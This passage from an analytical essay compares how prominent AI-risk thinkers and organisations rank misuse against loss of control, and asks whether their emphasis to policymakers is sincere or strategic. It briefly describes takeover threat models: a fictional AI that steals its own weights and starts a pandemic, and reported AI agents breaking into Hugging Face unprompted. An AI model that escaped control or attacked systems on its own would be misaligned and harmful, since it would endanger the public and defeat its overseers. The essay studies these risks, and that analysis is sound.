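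The change since 2023 is larger. In 2023 Christiano put the chance of AI takeover at 22% with no date attached, and in September 2026 he put 15% on the next three years alone. Either most of the risk now falls in those three years or his total has gone up. He has clearly changed how he ranks the risks by timing and may also have changed how he ranks them by probability. In November he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down, and cited hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

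In his November argument, Christiano did discuss hostile people, as thieves of AI technology. He wanted companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft, which he thought might take six to 12 months. Patel (2026), who interviewed him in *Paul Christiano*, summarized the reason: if China stole the technology while AI was rapidly improving itself, American companies could no longer slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. Christiano therefore wanted better security partly so that companies could still stop. In 2023 he had thought that a company with a good plan for noticing danger could justify continuing.

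His job and his stated belief changed at the same time, so one may explain the other. The OpenAI Foundation welcomed him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate. In the LessWrong discussion of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, a commenter thought he had softened his tone because he was now a director. If so, he was more worried than he sounded. That would fit his much starker language in November, when he said he was speaking as a private citizen. He is unlikely to have said such things if he wanted to protect the company.

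Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) said Christiano had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and be made safe. His belief in gradual development helps explain why his change of timing matters. But it is too simple to say he believed AI would be made safe, because in 2023 he had put the chance that humanity would ruin its future at 46%.

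Christiano once headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, whose draft guidelines dealt only with deliberate misuse. He did not rank misuse first in either his 2023 figures or his later statements, so the institute's focus is a poor guide to his own views.

### Karnofsky on bioweapons and concentrated power

In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky put the odds of AI going well at roughly even, though he thought humanity was handling it about as badly as it could. His estimate covers all the ways AI could go well or badly and doesn't separate the risk of misuse from the risk of loss of control.

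When asked about bioweapons, he called them "pretty high-ranking on my list of AI risks". He said that biological weapons have almost never caused a catastrophe, but that many natural pandemics have, on a scale beyond any other kind of disaster. He imagined the sort of person who now shoots up a school getting help from a true expert. He also thought it especially hard to say how anyone would stop an engineered pandemic.

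But Karnofsky cared most about concentration of power, in which AI systems, or people with bad intentions, could overpower everyone else put together. This category includes some cases of misuse and some of loss of control, so his answer is hard to count as a vote for either. It covers both a rogue AI and a dictator with an obedient one, but not a terrorist with a virus.

The interview's headings list cyberattacks and persuasion as overrated risks and automated AI research as the main worry. Cyberattacks and persuasion had both been among his six tripwires in 2024, although he already thought the case for cyberattacks was weaker. The following summer, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Because no person had ordered the attack, it supports his concern about AI that acts on its own at least as much as it counts against his view that cyberattacks are overrated.

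Karnofsky also said, speaking only for himself, that if he ran an AI company, no capability threshold would decide whether he paused development. He would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If its intentions were unclear, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve. So signs of misalignment mattered more to him than the weapons test he had described to Carnegie's readers the year before.

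There is no earlier figure to compare with Karnofsky's even odds, so they don't show whether he thinks the danger has grown. His view of severity seems consistent. He ranked bioweapons below concentrated power in 2025, and in 2026 he left help for novices out of the highest-stakes category. His job and tactics changed much more. The interviewer put his wife's stake in Anthropic at tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called worries about this "totally legitimate" and did not ask listeners to trust him.

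### Misuse in MIRI's strategy and research agenda

In mid-2023, MIRI began to put policy and public communication ahead of the technical research it was known for, and it announced the change early the next year. It had lost hope that researchers would solve alignment in time, and the public and officials had taken the idea of extinction more seriously than it expected. Its main goal became an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans.

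That strategy already addressed misuse. MIRI wanted the halt to last until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of the hands of anyone malicious or careless. Solving alignment would therefore not have been enough to end the halt.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI's technical governance team, Barnett and Scher (2025) named misuse as one of four catastrophes to avoid, along with loss of control, war between great powers, and a lasting tyranny or other irreversible, harmful state of the world. They called loss of control the "default" outcome of building superintelligence soon. Their definition of misuse is wider than usual because it includes disasters that careless people cause by accident.

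They then rated four possible futures on each danger:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world builds an "off switch" for AI development and then halts it | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| The US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies carry on with light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
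| Countries slow one another down by threatening sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

MIRI rates the risk of misuse as low in three of the four scenarios, and the risk of loss of control as low only in the first. Someone worried only about terrorists could accept an American government project, which would restrict access to the best models. Barnett and Scher reject that project chiefly because of the other three risks. The ratings are judgments, but they show that misuse contributes little to MIRI's case for a halt.

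MIRI still expects a halt to reduce misuse. The off switch would consist of the technology, laws and institutions that governments need to monitor and halt AI development. Governments that could track specialized AI chips and enforce limits on their use could stop a terrorist group's project as well as a company's. A halt would also prevent companies from publishing ever more capable models. Barnett and Scher thought this was important because they doubted that better defenses would be enough, since biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against.

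MIRI's *Summary* of the agenda, which describes the world as of April 2026, repeats that the monitoring "would also address misuse by bad actors". It criticizes light regulation for making bioweapons and terrorism more likely, then introduces loss of control with the words "most importantly".

The argument is strongest for future models. Someone who already has a copy of published weights could keep running the model, perhaps on hardware too small for inspectors to notice. MIRI would also let narrow AI for biology and medicine continue during a long halt, and some of those tools might help someone make weapons. Limits aimed at the largest training runs could easily miss such tools, which is why Biden's executive order set a much lower threshold for biological models. A halt would need separate biosecurity rules to deal with misuse thoroughly.

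MIRI's tactics changed a great deal between 2020 and 2026, but its ranking of risks by probability and severity hardly changed. MIRI came to address misuse more explicitly in its plans, partly because officials who doubt that AI will escape control might still want an off switch for other reasons.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). The claim applies to any company or group, whatever its intentions, because neither a terrorist nor a charity could control what they had built.

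This also explains why tests of today's models matter little to the book's argument. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about systems that do not exist yet. An evaluation of whether a chatbot can help a novice grow a virus provides evidence about a different kind of danger.

In the book's long story, the AI again uses biology. A system called Sable steals its own weights, gets access to laboratories and starts a pandemic. Later it improves itself and builds microscopic factories. Yudkowsky had told versions of this story in 2008 and 2022. Kraus replied that Sable might struggle to start a pandemic if laboratories had tighter security. Such security would also hinder a human attacker.

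Kraus also objected that the world in the story doesn't see the disaster coming, whereas real societies might experience job losses, deepfake scams or a bioterrorist attack first and regulate AI in response. Yudkowsky and Soares accept in the book's online supplement that the public may become more alarmed, but they think humanity responds badly to shocks. They can therefore agree that misuse may come first without expecting it to prepare anyone for superintelligence.

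*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a MIRI essay whose authors include Yudkowsky and Soares, gives the same ranking. It calls human extinction "the expected outcome" of building superintelligent AI with present methods. Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. That estimate leaves almost no probability that misuse or anything else would kill him, though someone who held it could still expect a terrible pandemic first.

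### Bostrom, Ord, Russell, Legg and the Future of Life Institute

Ord's 2020 estimates are still the clearest numerical comparison from before the turn. He rated unaligned AI three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics. In Christiano's 2023 breakdown, takeover is about two and a half times as likely as mass death from other causes. The two ratios measure different things, because Ord counted only catastrophes from which humanity never recovers, while Christiano's 9% for mass death from other causes includes wars. Neither of them estimated the risk of deliberate AI misuse separately.

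Russell listed loss of control first in his 2023 Senate testimony but misuse first in the 2024 joint letter. The change probably reflects the letter's purpose, since a letter urging a governor to sign a bill would naturally list risks in the bill's order. He gave no probabilities in either document.

In 2011 Legg ranked AI as the top risk, with pathogens a close second. In 2025 he and his colleagues at Google DeepMind divided severe risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrated on technical answers to misuse and misalignment. A company needs to work on both regardless of which one its founder fears more, so that focus doesn't show whether Legg would still rank AI itself first.

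The Future of Life Institute has usually listed the dangers side by side, as in its statements on the Senate hearing in 2023 and on SB 1047 in 2024. These lists are the organization's and may not match Tegmark's own ranking.

| Who | Before 2022 | Latest statement compared | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 2008, Yudkowsky's chapter: mainly well-meaning programmers who lose control | 2025, Bensinger and colleagues: extinction is the expected outcome of superintelligence | Tactics; no sign of a new ranking |
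| MIRI | 2010 paper: its aim is to reduce the risk from an intelligence explosion | April 2026, MIRI: loss of control is the likely default; a halt would also address misuse | Tactics |
| Bostrom | 2014, *Superintelligence*: catastrophe is a plausible default | Not compared | Unknown |
| Russell | 2014, press articles: loss of control | August 2024, joint letter: misuse first, compounded by autonomous agents | Tactics, as far as anyone can tell |
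| Christiano | December 2021, Filan: how AI could threaten humanity; no figure for misuse found | November 2026, Constantin: takeover within a year is nearer 10% than 1% | Belief about timing, perhaps about probability; also policy and job |
| Karnofsky | 2012, critique of the Singularity Institute; no numerical comparison found | July 2025, 80,000 Hours: concentrated power matters most, bioweapons rank high | Tactics and job |
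| Ord | 2020, *The Precipice*: unaligned AI 10%, engineered pandemics one in 30 | Not compared | Unknown |
| Legg | 2011, Kruel's interview: AI first, pathogens a close second | 2025, with Google DeepMind colleagues: misuse and misalignment both need technical work; no ranking | Unknown; no later ranking to compare |
| Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute | January 2015, open letter on AI safety research | 2024, the institute on SB 1047: accidents and misuse together; Tegmark's own view not compared | Tactics; no ranking to compare |

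The blank cells in the table are weak evidence. Bostrom and Ord may well have said more since, and someone who discusses only loss of control may have been asked only about that. Christiano's September statement, for example, explained why he had joined a board that oversees safety, and he could consider bioterrorism a serious danger without mentioning it there.

Wording can also mislead readers about how someone ranks risks. In 2019, for example, journalists concluded from an early version of one of Christiano's essays that he thought a sudden or violent AI takeover was fairly unlikely. Rankings of risks by ease of testing are even harder to trace, because people rarely state them. They reveal them by choosing an example, as Karnofsky did with weapons in 2024, but people may choose an example for other reasons.

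### Sincere or strategic emphasis

Some people who talk to officials about weapons may not think weapons are the main danger, as Soares charged in 2025. There is good evidence that people consider their audience when choosing which risks to emphasize. Hubinger openly recommended measuring whatever policymakers notice most, and the 2023 comment that Christiano probably wrote advised against putting self-replication first on a public list.

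Karnofsky described similar pressures in the 2025 interview. He said that asking for a policy does not reliably make it more likely, and that advocates have to consider what might pass and how people will react. He thought that if Anthropic had campaigned for an AI licensing system, for example, it would have failed and lost a great deal of credibility. He was talking about policies, but the same reasoning would lead an organization to say less about takeover than its staff believe.

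There is also evidence that some of these thinkers were really worried about biological risks. Legg and Ord both ranked engineered disease second to AI, or near it, before misuse tests became common. MIRI includes misuse among its catastrophes even though its case for a halt doesn't depend on it. Karnofsky ranked bioweapons high when speaking at length to an audience already worried about takeover, where he had little to gain by doing so.

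His remarks on hacking are stronger evidence that he didn't choose subjects only to please officials. In June 2025 the American government put cybersecurity first among the risks it wanted to test for. A month later, he let an interviewer describe cyberattacks as an overrated risk.

Karnofsky was probably both sincere and strategic. He feared engineered pandemics, and he used weapons as his example for readers new to the subject because they made the risk clear. His message to different audiences varied more in emphasis than in substance. He had also been open about his larger worry. In 2023, almost a year before his first Carnegie paper, he wrote that he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him.

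Soares's charge is more plausible against people who never mention loss of control to anyone in government. None of the founding thinkers fits that description well. The people at his 2024 dinner might, but he did not name them, so nobody can compare their remarks there with their earlier statements.
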